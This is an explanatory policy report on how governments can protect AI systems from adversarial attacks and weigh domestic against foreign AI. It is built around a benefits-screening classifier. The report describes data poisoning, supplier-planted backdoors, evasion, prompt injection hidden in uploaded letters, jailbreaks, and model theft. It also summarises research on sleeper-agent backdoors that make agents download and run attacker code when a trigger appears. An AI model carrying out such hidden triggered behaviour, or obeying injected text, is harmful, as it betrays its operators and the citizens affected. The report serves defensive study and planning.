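# National strategy for protecting AI systems from adversarial attacks, and the choice between domestic and foreign AI

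## Attacks on AI systems, and what sovereignty means for AI

An adversarial attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make the system fail, or to copy it or its data, by exploiting how it learns or responds. Such attacks are possible because most modern AI relies on models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers learned from data, called weights, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Anyone who can influence the data, the inputs or the weights can influence what the model does. Spam filters were among the earliest targets, in the 2000s, and the research field that grew up around the problem is called adversarial machine learning.

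AI systems now check identities, read medical scans and screen applications for public money, so an attack can harm people who never chose to use AI. Many governments also worry that they depend on a small number of companies and countries for the models and the machines that run them. AI sovereignty is a state's ability to decide which AI systems it uses and on what terms, and to keep them running if others object. Protection and sovereignty are separate problems, since a domestic model can have much worse defences than a foreign one. They are linked in practice because whoever supplies a model is well placed to tamper with it or withdraw it.

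### One model, from data collection to use

A welfare ministry might want a model to screen claims for housing benefit. The model would be a classifier, which sorts each input into one of a few categories, in this case "pay" or "send to an investigator". The ministry collects past claims, each with a label recording whether caseworkers found fraud. A training program runs through these claims many times, compares the model's prediction with the label, and adjusts the model's weights a little to reduce the error. Staff then test the model on claims they held back from training. Once in use, the model sorts new claims, which have no labels. Every few months the ministry retrains it on recent claims.

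Data poisoning happens at the collection stage, when an attacker plants material in the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. A corrupt official could change labels, while outsiders could only file claims for someone honest to label. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this restricted version clean-label poisoning in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the standard American reference on the subject, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The attacker may want to ruin the classifier for everyone, which ordinary accuracy figures will usually reveal, or to make it wrong about a few dozen chosen claims, which they probably will not. Poisoning is hard to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The documented cases that Vassilev and colleagues list, including Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016 and Google's Gmail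 spam filter at about the same time, all involved systems that kept learning from what outsiders sent them. The ministry's regular retraining gives attackers the same opportunity.

Most ministries would hire a contractor to train a model or adapt one that somebody else had already trained, and whoever supplies the model or the training code can alter the model directly. They could insert a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A backdoored classifier could sort claims correctly in every test the ministry ran, then pass a fraudulent claim because it contained an odd but harmless-looking combination of entries. The attacker has to act both during training and when filing the claim that contains the trigger.

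In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a model in use gives the wrong output, for instance by rewording a false claim until the classifier passes it. This requires no access to the model's training. The American company ID.me, whose face recognition several state agencies used to verify people claiming unemployment benefits, detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, Vassilev and colleagues report. People wore masks, held up videos of someone else, or used deepfakes (realistic images made with AI). The figure excludes attempts that ID.me missed, and some attempts did succeed. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man used wigs and fake driving licences to get past the company's checks in a $2.5 million fraud.

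Suppose the ministry adds a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to summarise the letters that claimants upload. Attackers could then use prompt injection, which is text placed in a language model's input that it wrongly follows as an instruction. For example, a landlord's letter might contain a line telling the system to describe the claim as verified. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes prompt injection as the work of a user who writes an input designed to make the model behave in an unintended way. In the ministry's case, the user is an innocent caseworker and the attacker is whoever wrote the letter. The NIST report has a separate chapter on this indirect form. Direct attacks by the user include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore the limits its developer set.

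A thief can steal a model while it is in use, or at any other time when its weights are on a machine that someone can break into. The thief may copy the weights, or may send the model many inputs, record the answers and train an imitation on them. This second method, called distillation, is an ordinary engineering technique that counts as theft when the model's owner has not allowed it. A gang with a copy of the ministry's classifier could test doctored claims in private and file only the ones that passed. Vassilev and colleagues make the more general point that extracting a model is often a step towards another attack.

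Data extraction targets the people whose records were used to train a model. An attacker may try to use the model's answers to reconstruct parts of those records, or to find out whether a particular person's record was among them, which researchers call membership inference. Membership alone can be damaging. If a model was trained only on patients with a rare disease, knowing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. If the ministry had trained a model only on confirmed frauds, saying that someone's record was included would amount to accusing them of fraud.

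Some of these risks remain after the classifier is retired. The NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* include a duty to "minimise an adversary's knowledge" at the end of a system's life. Discarded weights would help anyone studying the replacement model.

### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and ordinary hacking

The attacks described so far target AI systems. Policy papers often group them with two other threats. The first is attacks carried out with AI, whose targets may contain no AI. Criminals might use a language model to write ten thousand plausible claims, or to find a hole in the ministry's payment website. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* announcement concerns this threat, warning that "tech on the cheap" has exposed British organisations to AI that uncovers and exploits old weaknesses. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* assesses trends in this threat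 up to 2028. The second is ordinary hacking, in which an intruder who knows nothing about machine learning could steal an administrator's password and change the classifier's decisions in the database.

The categories partly overlap. A deepfake used to fool a facial recognition check is an attack on AI that uses AI, and a stolen password may give an attacker the access needed to poison training data. Official bodies also define adversarial machine learning differently. In the United States, Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that run AI to the existing cybersecurity literature. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) uses a wider definition, the exploitation of weaknesses in machine-learning components "including hardware, software, workflows and supply chains". The American approach splits model theft, treating imitation of a model through its answers as adversarial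 machine learning and the copying of its weights file as a conventional cybersecurity breach. The owner's loss is much the same either way, so a national strategy has to cover both.

The distinction matters mainly because the remedies differ. Better passwords do not fix a poisoned data set, and a ministry that spends its whole AI security budget on repairing its websites faster leaves its classifier as vulnerable as before.

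### Why a patch rarely cures a learned weakness

A programmer can remove a fault in the payment website by finding the wrong line of code, correcting it, testing it and releasing the correction. A weakness learned from data can't be traced to a line of code. The classifier passes a doctored claim because a great many weights, each reasonable given the training data, add up to the wrong answer for that claim, so nobody can identify a single weight to change.

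The usual remedy is to retrain the model with the doctored claim, correctly labelled, among the examples. This helps with that claim and similar ones, but generally makes the model less accurate on honest claims. The attacker can still look for a different alteration, and stronger attacks have repeatedly defeated defences that looked sound when published. Switching to another model may not help much, because attacks designed against one model often work on others trained for the same task. Some backdoors survive further training on clean data. Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for widely used learning algorithms.

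For language models, by contrast, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) proves that some prompt will get past any finite set of guardrails, the rules, filters and extra training meant to keep a model from producing forbidden output. The proof builds on a form of Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which holds that for any fixed checking procedure there is some truth it cannot verify. Adding a guardrail against the prompt that got through creates another finite set, to which the same argument applies.

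The proof shows only that the prompt exists. It gives no method for finding it and no estimate of how long the search would take, which is most of what a defender needs to know. It also depends on human language being open-ended, so it may not extend to a classifier that reads a form with fixed boxes. The case against relying on patches for such a classifier rests on experience. The advice that NIST attached to the proof in June 2026 is sensible for both kinds of system. It recommends keeping red teams (people employed to attack a system before real attackers do) at work all the time, updating the defences with what they find, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make a new exploit cost more than attackers can afford.

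Conventional fixes are still useful around the model. The ministry can limit how many queries one account may send, or require a human signature above a certain sum. Both measures reduce what an attacker gains by fooling the classifier, although neither repairs it.

### The American and British classifications

The NIST report of March 2025 comes closest to giving the field a common vocabulary. In it, Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive AI, such as the ministry's classifier, from generative AI, such as the language model that summarises letters. They classify each attack by the stage of the system's life cycle at which it occurs and by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge.

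An attacker may aim to break availability, so that legitimate users cannot rely on the system; to violate integrity, so that the system produces the output the attacker wants; or to compromise privacy, which in this scheme covers secrets about the model as well as about people. For generative AI, the scheme adds misuse, in which the attacker gets round the restrictions on what the model will do. For predictive AI, it lists six kinds of access: control of the training data, the model, the inputs to the deployed system or the source code; the ability to send queries; and "label limit", which describes the clean-label case, although it is a restriction on the attacker. In white-box attacks the attacker knows everything about the system, in black-box attacks the attacker knows little or nothing about its insides, and grey-box attacks fall in between.

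A gang that rewords false claims until one passes is thus attempting an integrity violation at the deployment stage, with control of inputs and black-box knowledge. If the ministry had built its system on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, the same gang would start with much of what a white-box attack requires. White-box testing, which assumes a worst-case attacker, is therefore close to realistic for such a system.

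The taxonomy does not indicate how likely each attack is, and it includes no recommendation on how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. A government therefore cannot set its priorities from the taxonomy alone.

The NCSC has published its own framework, which distinguishes seven classes of attack. According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, five of these target training (training data poisoning and malicious model training), the finished model and its inputs (model artifact manipulation and model input manipulation), and the hardware. The other two, model characterisation and model inversion, appear from their names to be ways of learning about a model or the data behind it. The table pairs the British classes with the American headings based on the names of the British classes, so the less obvious pairings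 are approximate.

| Attack | Where it strikes | Goal in Vassilev and colleagues | Nearest NCSC class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Data collection, retraining | Availability or integrity | Training data poisoning |
| Backdoor planted by a supplier | Training, delivery of the model | Integrity | Malicious model training; model artifact manipulation |
| Evasion | Use | Integrity | Model input manipulation |
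| Prompt injection | Use | Any of the four | Model input manipulation |
| Model theft by imitation | Use | Privacy | Model characterisation |
| Model theft by copying weights | Wherever the weights are stored | Left to ordinary cybersecurity | No obvious class |
| Data extraction | Use | Privacy | Model inversion |

The British classes describe what the attacker does, and the NCSC maps them to eight possible goals, including reconnaissance, wasting resources, embedding hidden behaviours and gaining wider access to a system. Hardware attacks have their own class, whereas in the American scheme for predictive AI they appear mainly as one technique for extracting a model. The NCSC also singles out hardware attacks and malicious training as areas that need more research. The British list is probably easier to use for an official deciding what to guard, but the American goals are a better starting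 point for deciding which harms to citizens matter most. There is little disagreement about the state of the defences. Digital Watch reports that the NCSC regards standard security controls as the foundation and the dedicated ones for machine learning as immature.

On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the current American vocabulary, open for comment until 18 December. The draft concentrates on agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as browsing the web or running commands, as well as producing text. It also replaces "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence.

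### AI sovereignty as a matter of degree

Writers disagree about what AI sovereignty means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes two definitions. The World Economic Forum defines sovereign AI as reducing "reliance on foreign AI technologies" by developing domestic ones, while IBM defines it as an organisation's or nation's capacity to control its AI technology. A ministry that runs a foreign open-weight model on its own computers is fairly sovereign by IBM's definition but not very sovereign by the Forum's. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* notes that companies add to the confusion by using the word to mean keeping AI on their own premises and avoiding dependence on a vendor, without reference to any nation.

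It is more useful to define sovereignty by the choices a state still has. The House of Lords Library, writing about digital sovereignty in general, cites a description of agency as the capacity to make a "deliberate decision" instead of being forced down a path by circumstance. In Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026), AI sovereignty is a spectrum of strategies for increasing a country's capacity to make independent decisions about AI. On this view a state has more or less of it, and may have plenty in one layer of the technology and hardly any in another. For the benefits classifier the layers would be these:

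- Chips, the processors that train and run the model. Those the ministry has already bought go on working if the seller's government turns hostile, but replacements may not arrive.
- Data centres, the buildings that house the chips, with their power supply and network connections.
- Data, meaning the past claims and the right to decide who sees them.
- Models. The ministry may hold the weights, or it may only send queries to a company that holds them and can change the model or cut off access.
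- Operators, the people who have the administrator passwords, install updates and know how to retrain the system.
- The law that binds those operators. A foreign company with a data centre on the ministry's own soil may still have to obey orders from its home government.

CSET repeats a different list with five parts: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Chatham House, the London policy institute, thinks energy could plausibly become the main bottleneck for AI by 2030. The list has no separate place for operators or law, although these may determine who can switch a system off. Sovereignty can also be partial. Chatham House thinks domestic data centres benefit a middle-sized power somewhat even if foreign firms build them or the components come from abroad.

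The layers also matter for security. A contractor that trains the classifier, hosts it and maintains its code has most of the kinds of access that Vassilev and colleagues list for attackers, whether the contractor is domestic or foreign. If it is foreign, a second government may also be able to compel it.

States give several reasons for wanting more sovereignty. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tabassi, 2026) names national security and economic competitiveness, and links the rise of the idea to growing dependence on a few firms and jurisdictions. The concentration is greatest in data centres. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* reports that the United States and China together control more than 90 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity for AI. Other countries increasingly see this dependence as a strategic vulnerability or a source of leverage for others. Governments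 also want to be able to regulate the AI that their citizens use, which is harder when the model and its operators are in another country.

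## Deciding which AI systems to protect first

A government cannot give every AI system the same protection, and it may not know which systems its citizens depend on. To find out, it can check public registers of AI use and its own purchasing records, and ask hospitals, banks and utilities.

### Finding the systems

According to the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory*, US federal agencies publish their AI uses at least once a year, partly under the AI in Government Act of 2020. The latest combined list came out on 14 April 2026. It contains 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Only 1,818 of them had reached a pilot or full deployment, so nobody relies on about half of the listed systems yet.

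The doubling exaggerates the growth in actual use. FedScoop reports that NASA's entries rose by roughly 2,260 per cent to 425, which implies that NASA had about 18 the year before. That rise accounts for more than a fifth of the total increase. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts agencies differently and puts the growth at 69 per cent.

For setting priorities, the most useful entries are the 445 that agencies marked as "high-impact", meaning the AI's output is the principal basis for some outcome. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the deployed ones lacked some of the required information on risk. The 2024 definition was wider and included systems that "significantly influence" an outcome. Agencies downgraded 32 uses between the two editions, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. The older definition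 was better for security purposes, because an attacker can also exploit a system that only influences an outcome. For example, a model that sorts a queue of hospital scans affects which patients wait, even if a doctor makes every diagnosis.

Purchasing records help to identify suppliers. Most of the 2025 inventory entries do not record who developed the system. Contractors were involved in developing 72 per cent of the deployed systems for which this information is available. An earlier edition linked uses to particular contracts, according to the CIO Council's *AI in Action*. But contracts are a poor guide to models embedded in software that an agency bought for another purpose. The National Archives' *Inventory of NARA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Cases* includes Google's Gemini, which the agency uses within Google's email and document software. An official searching contracts for "artificial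 intelligence" could easily overlook an office suite, and a supplier can add a model in an update years after the sale.

Staff also use AI tools that their employer never approved, known as shadow AI. In an IBM survey of organisations that had suffered data breaches, 43 per cent reported a security incident involving such tools, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026). Purchasing records will not show most of these tools, but network traffic, sign-on logs and expense claims for AI subscriptions might.

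The federal list leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and it was never meant to cover private hospitals or banks. A government has to ask those organisations about their systems, preferably through regulators that can require an answer. Specific questions work better than "Do you use AI?", which the person filling in the form may not be able to answer. Useful questions include which decisions involve software that scores, ranks or recommends, who supplies that software, what model is inside it, who can send it inputs, and how long the organisation could manage without it. A government can use legal lists of high-risk systems to decide where to start asking.

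Suppliers should get the same questions. If one company sells the same scan-reading model to forty hospitals, an inventory may show forty separate uses even though they all depend on one model that could fail everywhere at once.

### Estonia's Minimum Viable State

Estonia's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs published *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, June 2026), a doctrine for sorting a country's digital systems by importance. Ten people from government, banking, academia and the technology company Nortal wrote the paper, which is advice and has no legal force. It recommends six policies: choose the functions that must not fail, harden shared services such as digital identity, enforce minimum security standards, give defenders legal authority to act within hours, train a national cyber workforce that includes reservists, and tell the public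 about serious incidents within 24 hours. The paper is mainly about attacks carried out with AI, but its first policy, on choosing critical functions, is also useful for protecting AI.

That policy is to designate a Minimum Viable State, the set of functions that a country cannot lose for even an hour. A function qualifies only if its loss would, within hours at most, directly endanger lives, public order, constitutional government, the state's authority, the settlement of payments or public trust across the country. Political importance alone is not enough. A service with an acceptable degraded mode, meaning a worse but tolerable way of carrying on, stays off the list. Raieste and colleagues want the list capped and written into law, because defending every function equally would leave them all poorly defended.

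The top tier includes population registers, control of the electricity grid, hospital and emergency-line systems, and core payments, where the country can tolerate only minutes of disruption. The second tier includes taxes and benefits, which can run in degraded form for hours or days. The third tier is the wider economy, which has to meet only a basic standard. For every function in the top tier, the state keeps a register of what the function depends on, who supplies it, where the supplier is based and what the fallback is, and it rehearses that fallback on a published schedule. In 2017, a flaw in identity card chips forced Estonia to suspend the certificates on some 750,000 cards, but the country kept working because people had other ways to prove who they were.

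An AI model is usually only one component of a function, so it does not automatically belong in the same tier as the function. Hospital systems are in the top tier, but a model that sorts scans by urgency may not need to be, as long as radiologists can read the scans in order of arrival if the model fails. If a hospital comes to rely on the model and cuts radiologists' posts, it loses that fallback, and the model may then need to move to the top tier even though no one decided to make it critical.

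The Estonian test also misses some AI failures, because it considers how long a country can do without a function, and a poisoned or deceived model usually keeps running. If a triage model spends four months putting stroke patients at the back of the queue, there is no outage, so nobody switches to the fallback. A government should therefore also ask how long a model could be wrong before anyone noticed, and whether the harm could be undone. If the housing-benefit classifier wrongly rejected honest claims for a year, the ministry could still pay those people what it owed them, but a hospital cannot undo the harm of treating a stroke too late.

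### Describing the attacker

The likelihood of an attack depends on the potential attacker's motive, resources and access, which together make up an attacker profile. A gang that wants benefit money may have a few thousand euros and some patience, but can do little more than file claims, so it is limited to evasion and whatever poisoning it can do through those claims, unless it bribes an official. It also wants the classifier to keep working and its fraud to go unnoticed. A foreign intelligence service might spend two years getting inside the contractor that trains a hospital's model. A disgruntled employee of that contractor has few resources but already has access.

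An attacker's motive affects which system it targets. Raieste and colleagues argue that when hostile states attack democracies, they often want to make the country look broken to its own citizens and seldom want to destroy something. For that purpose, a government chatbot that gives absurd advice might be a better target than a benefits classifier, even if the advice does people very little harm.

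An attacker's resources are harder to judge. The Estonian paper associates state units with tampering in the software supply chain, criminal crews with ransomware against hospitals, and political activists with knocking websites offline around political deadlines. But it also describes states that buy help from contractors and criminals, so a clumsy attack may have a well-funded sponsor. Skill has become less of a barrier, and the paper estimates that an attempted intrusion took months of expert work in 2018 but takes hours of computing in 2026. The estimate covers ordinary hacking, which is one way to reach a model's training data or weights.

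Access deserves the most attention because it is the part of the profile a defender can change. If the chatbot can read the benefits database, anyone who can type into the chatbot has some access to the database, so the chatbot needs the same protection as the database.

### A worked ranking

One way to compare systems is to estimate the average yearly loss from attacks on each. The estimate is the product of the number of people exposed, the share of them a successful attack would harm, the loss per person harmed, and the chance of such an attack in a given year. The figures below are invented to show the method.

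| System | People exposed | Share harmed | Loss per person | Loss from one attack | Yearly chance | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits classifier | 2 million | 1% | €1,500 | €30 million | 5% | €1.5 million |
| Scan triage | 200,000 | 0.5% | €100,000 | €100 million | 1% | €1 million |
| Public chatbot | 5 million | 0.1% | €400 | €2 million | 30% | €0.6 million |

The classifier comes first. The chatbot has the most users and by far the highest chance of attack, but it comes last because bad advice costs few people much money. The classifier ranks above the scan triage model if the yearly chance of an attack on triage is 1 per cent. At 1.5 per cent their average losses are equal, and at 3 per cent the triage model's is €3 million, twice the classifier's. The order therefore depends on whether a successful attack on the triage model happens about once in a hundred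 years or once in fifty, and nobody has observed such models for nearly that long.

The loss per person matters as much. The €100,000 figure has to cover harms ranging from a week of anxiety to death, and choosing it is partly a moral judgement. At €150,000, the triage model ranks equal with the classifier even if the chance of attack stays the same.

### How often attacks happen

The most common evidence about attacks on AI comes from laboratory demonstrations, in which researchers choose the conditions and often have full knowledge of how the model works. The results show that an attack is possible and roughly how much damage it could do, which helps with the "share harmed" column. They do not show whether anyone will attempt the attack outside a laboratory.

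Reported incidents show what real attackers want and try. Attackers tried to fool ID.me's face checks 80,000 times in half a year, which suggests that a system guarding money is almost certain to face some attempt. It is therefore more useful to know how many attempts succeed, so the table counts only successful attacks. Reports give a minimum count, since victims may hide an attack or never notice it. A hospital, for example, would find it hard to tell an error caused by manipulation from an ordinary one, so a lack of reported attacks on triage models is only weak evidence that none have occurred.

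Surveys come closest to measuring how often attacks occur. IBM (2026) published one in July, in which the research firm Ponemon Institute studied 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20 per cent reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. ComplexDiscovery puts the figure at 21 per cent, or about 126 organisations, up from 13 per cent a year earlier.

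The 21 per cent figure does not belong in the table's "yearly chance" column, because the sample included only organisations that had already suffered a breach. If one organisation in ten has a breach each year, 21 per cent of breaches is about 2 per cent of all organisations. If one in fifty does, it is about 0.4 per cent. Scan triage overtakes the classifier at 1.5 per cent, which lies between these two results, so even a good survey of this kind would not settle the ranking.

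The rise from 13 to 21 per cent is also hard to interpret. Ponemon draws a new sample each year, and organisations may have more AI to attack. Ponemon chose the sample by judgement, not at random, the answers are self-reported, and IBM sells the kind of security products that its findings favour. Because the survey covers data breaches, it would probably miss a gang that got false claims past a classifier without stealing any records. IBM's headline figure, that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", covers attacks carried out with AI rather than attacks on it, so it is not relevant to this ranking.

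IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) is more informative about how attackers get in. The two most common causes of the AI breaches, at 27 per cent each, were compromised applications, plug-ins and APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data) and badly configured cloud services. Some attacks targeted the models themselves. Of the organisations with an AI incident, 21 per cent reported evasion, 17 per cent prompt injection and 15 per cent data poisoning. Only 13 per cent of all the organisations surveyed had an AI incident, so poisoning affected about 2 per cent of the full sample. A further 8 per cent did not know whether their breach had involved AI.

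According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 92 per cent of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper controls on who could use their AI systems. This is less striking given that only 40 per cent of all the breached organisations had access controls on their AI models and data. It still suggests that a government should check passwords and permissions before paying for more advanced defences.

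### Ranking when the chances are barely known

With such weak evidence, one option is to ignore probability and rank systems by the loss from a single successful attack. Scan triage then comes first at €100 million, followed by the classifier at €30 million and the chatbot at €2 million. The Estonian tiers are similar, since they depend on what the country would lose and not on how likely the loss is. This makes sense for a short list of vital functions. But a government that ranked every system this way would spend its whole budget on preventing disasters that perhaps nobody is planning, and would leave the benefits system exposed to weekly theft by gangs.

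It is more sensible to use ranges and check which conclusions hold throughout them. With the other figures unchanged, the chatbot overtakes the classifier only if the chatbot's yearly chance exceeds 75 per cent or the classifier's falls below 2 per cent. Ranking the chatbot last is therefore fairly safe in terms of direct losses, although the table leaves out the damage to public trust that a hostile state might want to cause. The order of the other two is unknown, so a ministry should treat them as joint first.

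The ministry can then compare the price of each protective measure with the loss it prevents. Suppose a measure halves the chance of a successful attack on scan triage. It saves €0.5 million a year if the chance was 1 per cent, and €1.5 million if it was 3 per cent. If the measure costs €300,000 a year, it is worth buying either way, and the ministry doesn't need to settle which estimate is right. If it costs €1 million, it is worth buying only if the higher estimate is right, and it would be worth hiring a red team first to find out how hard the attack is.

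Attackers also adapt to new protections. A gang that can no longer fool the classifier may turn to the identity check or to an official with access to the database, so the ministry has to redo the estimates after each major improvement in defenses and when new incident reports come in.

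## Keeping poisoned data and tampered models out

Someone may corrupt a model long before a ministry buys it, through a supplier the ministry has never dealt with. Preventing this requires protecting the integrity of data and models, which is different from keeping them secret. Banerjee, who writes for the compute policy team at the think tank IAPS, argues that integrity is in some ways harder to preserve in AI than in ordinary software, because poisoned training examples leave "no obvious fingerprints" in the finished model.

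### How poisoned data changes a model

A training program adjusts a model's weights to fit each record's label in the same way, whether the record is genuine or planted. One planted record changes the weights very little, but many consistent ones can change them a lot, especially if no genuine records counteract them.

Suppose a corrupt official goes through the past claims that will train the housing-benefit classifier and relabels 60 fraudulent ones as honest. All 60 name the same letting agency. Training then adjusts the classifier's weights so that the agency's name counts in favour of paying a claim, and months later the classifier passes new fraudulent claims that name the agency. Because the error is targeted, the ministry's accuracy test would barely detect it. If 30 of the 20,000 claims held back for testing name the agency, and the classifier gets all 30 wrong, accuracy falls by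 0.15 percentage points. The held-back claims come from the same files, so if the official relabelled those too, the test would count the wrong answers as correct and accuracy might not fall at all.

Degrading the model generally would take more effort, because the official would have to change labels throughout the files, and the drop in accuracy would be easier to notice. The test would not detect a backdoor, because no held-back claim contains the trigger.

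Poisoned data can enter a language model's training in either of two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, the developer uses a much smaller set of chosen examples to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A customer may later train the model on more examples to adapt it to a particular job, which is called fine-tuning. Poisoned pretraining data can affect users only if its effects persist through all later training.

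### The routes in

The open web is the easiest route for poisoned data, since anyone can publish a page, edit a wiki or leave a comment. Purchased and public datasets often come from the web as well. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and if the owner of an address lets it lapse, an attacker can buy it and change its content. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) credit an earlier team with showing that this attack is practical and that editing Wikipedia can also work.

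Fine-tuning datasets are harder for attackers to reach, but a few poisoned examples in them can have a large effect. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 100 poisoned examples let an attacker use a trigger phrase to steer a model's answers on many kinds of task. Attackers can also poison user feedback. Many chatbots ask users to rate answers, and a developer who trains on those ratings gives some influence over the model to anyone with an account, including an organised group with thousands of accounts.

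An attacker can tamper with a downloadable model without touching its training data. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* recounts a demonstration called PoisonGPT, in which researchers edited the open-weight model GPT-J to spread misinformation in response to chosen words. They then put it on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, to show how people might unknowingly download it. The method has since become more dangerous. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent into a "sleeper agent" by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model. When a trigger appears, the agent carries out the attacker's command. The technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique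 for AI agents*.

Many people may have had the chance to tamper with a model. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists the original developer, anyone who later fine-tunes the model, merges it with another or compresses it to run on cheaper machines, and the service that distributes it. Matsuoka recommends assessing the history and behaviour of the exact model file, and does not count a model's country of origin as evidence of a backdoor.

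### 250 poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that attacking the models they trained took a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, regardless of how much training data there was. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. That would make large models fairly safe, because even 0.1 per cent of their training data is an enormous amount of text to plant.

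The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter. In separate runs, the two smaller sizes also got half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

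Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred tokens of gibberish. To test whether a model had learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, the researchers measured perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, which rises sharply when a model writes nonsense. An increase of 50 meant a noticeable failure. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack did not work with 100.

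The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the share of the largest dataset that the attacker controlled was:

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 per cent

The same documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's standard 12 billion training tokens. For the largest model, the share was less than a twentieth of that, and the attack worked about as well. If the attack had required 0.1 per cent of the training data, poisoning the largest model would have taken roughly 155,000 such documents. A likely explanation is that the trigger never appears in the clean text, so training on more of that text doesn't make the model unlearn it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

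The planted behaviour in this experiment, producing gibberish, was only a nuisance. It could make a chatbot useless whenever someone mentioned a chosen name, but it would not steal anything or give false advice. The 13-billion-parameter model was also far smaller than today's best models, and nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough to poison those. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model from English to German.

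They came closer to a serious attack by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. This attack requires access to the fine-tuning data. Developers often collect such data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but researchers have studied how practical this is much less than they have studied attacks through the web.

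### Backdoors that make agents act

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in AI agents by poisoning their pretraining data. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1 per cent were poisoned. Three stages of clean post-training then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. When the trigger appears in the finished agent's input, the agent issues a command to download a program from the attacker's address and run it. The attacker can replace that program at any time without touching the model again.

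The attack's success depended heavily on the trigger. One trigger was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could turn up on that company's own machines without the attacker doing anything. After all the post-training, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of the prompts with the file path, but on 10.5 per cent of those with the rare characters. Allowing 32 tries makes the attack look more reliable than it is, since a chance of about 8 per cent per try would be enough to produce the higher figure, but the measure is still reasonable for an agent that may meet the trigger dozens of times a day.

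Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06 per cent of tries. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5 per cent on general ability, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean one.

A poison share of 0.1 per cent was about 500,000 documents in this experiment. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005 per cent, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4 per cent of prompts. That figure comes from a single run with the rare characters, and a run with twenty times as much poison produced only 0.8 per cent, so the result is noisy. The finding that 250 documents are enough therefore does not apply to this kind of backdoor, at least not at a rate most attackers would find useful, though an intelligence service with a single target might settle for 1.4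 per cent.

More worryingly, the attack worked better on larger models. With the file path as trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 51.9 and then 92.7 per cent as model size increased. If the trend continued, the largest commercial models would be at least as vulnerable, but that is a long extrapolation because a 4-billion-parameter model is tiny by current standards. The experiment also tested only a fixed command, so it does not show whether an attacker could plant a more flexible behaviour, such as a habit of writing subtly insecure code.

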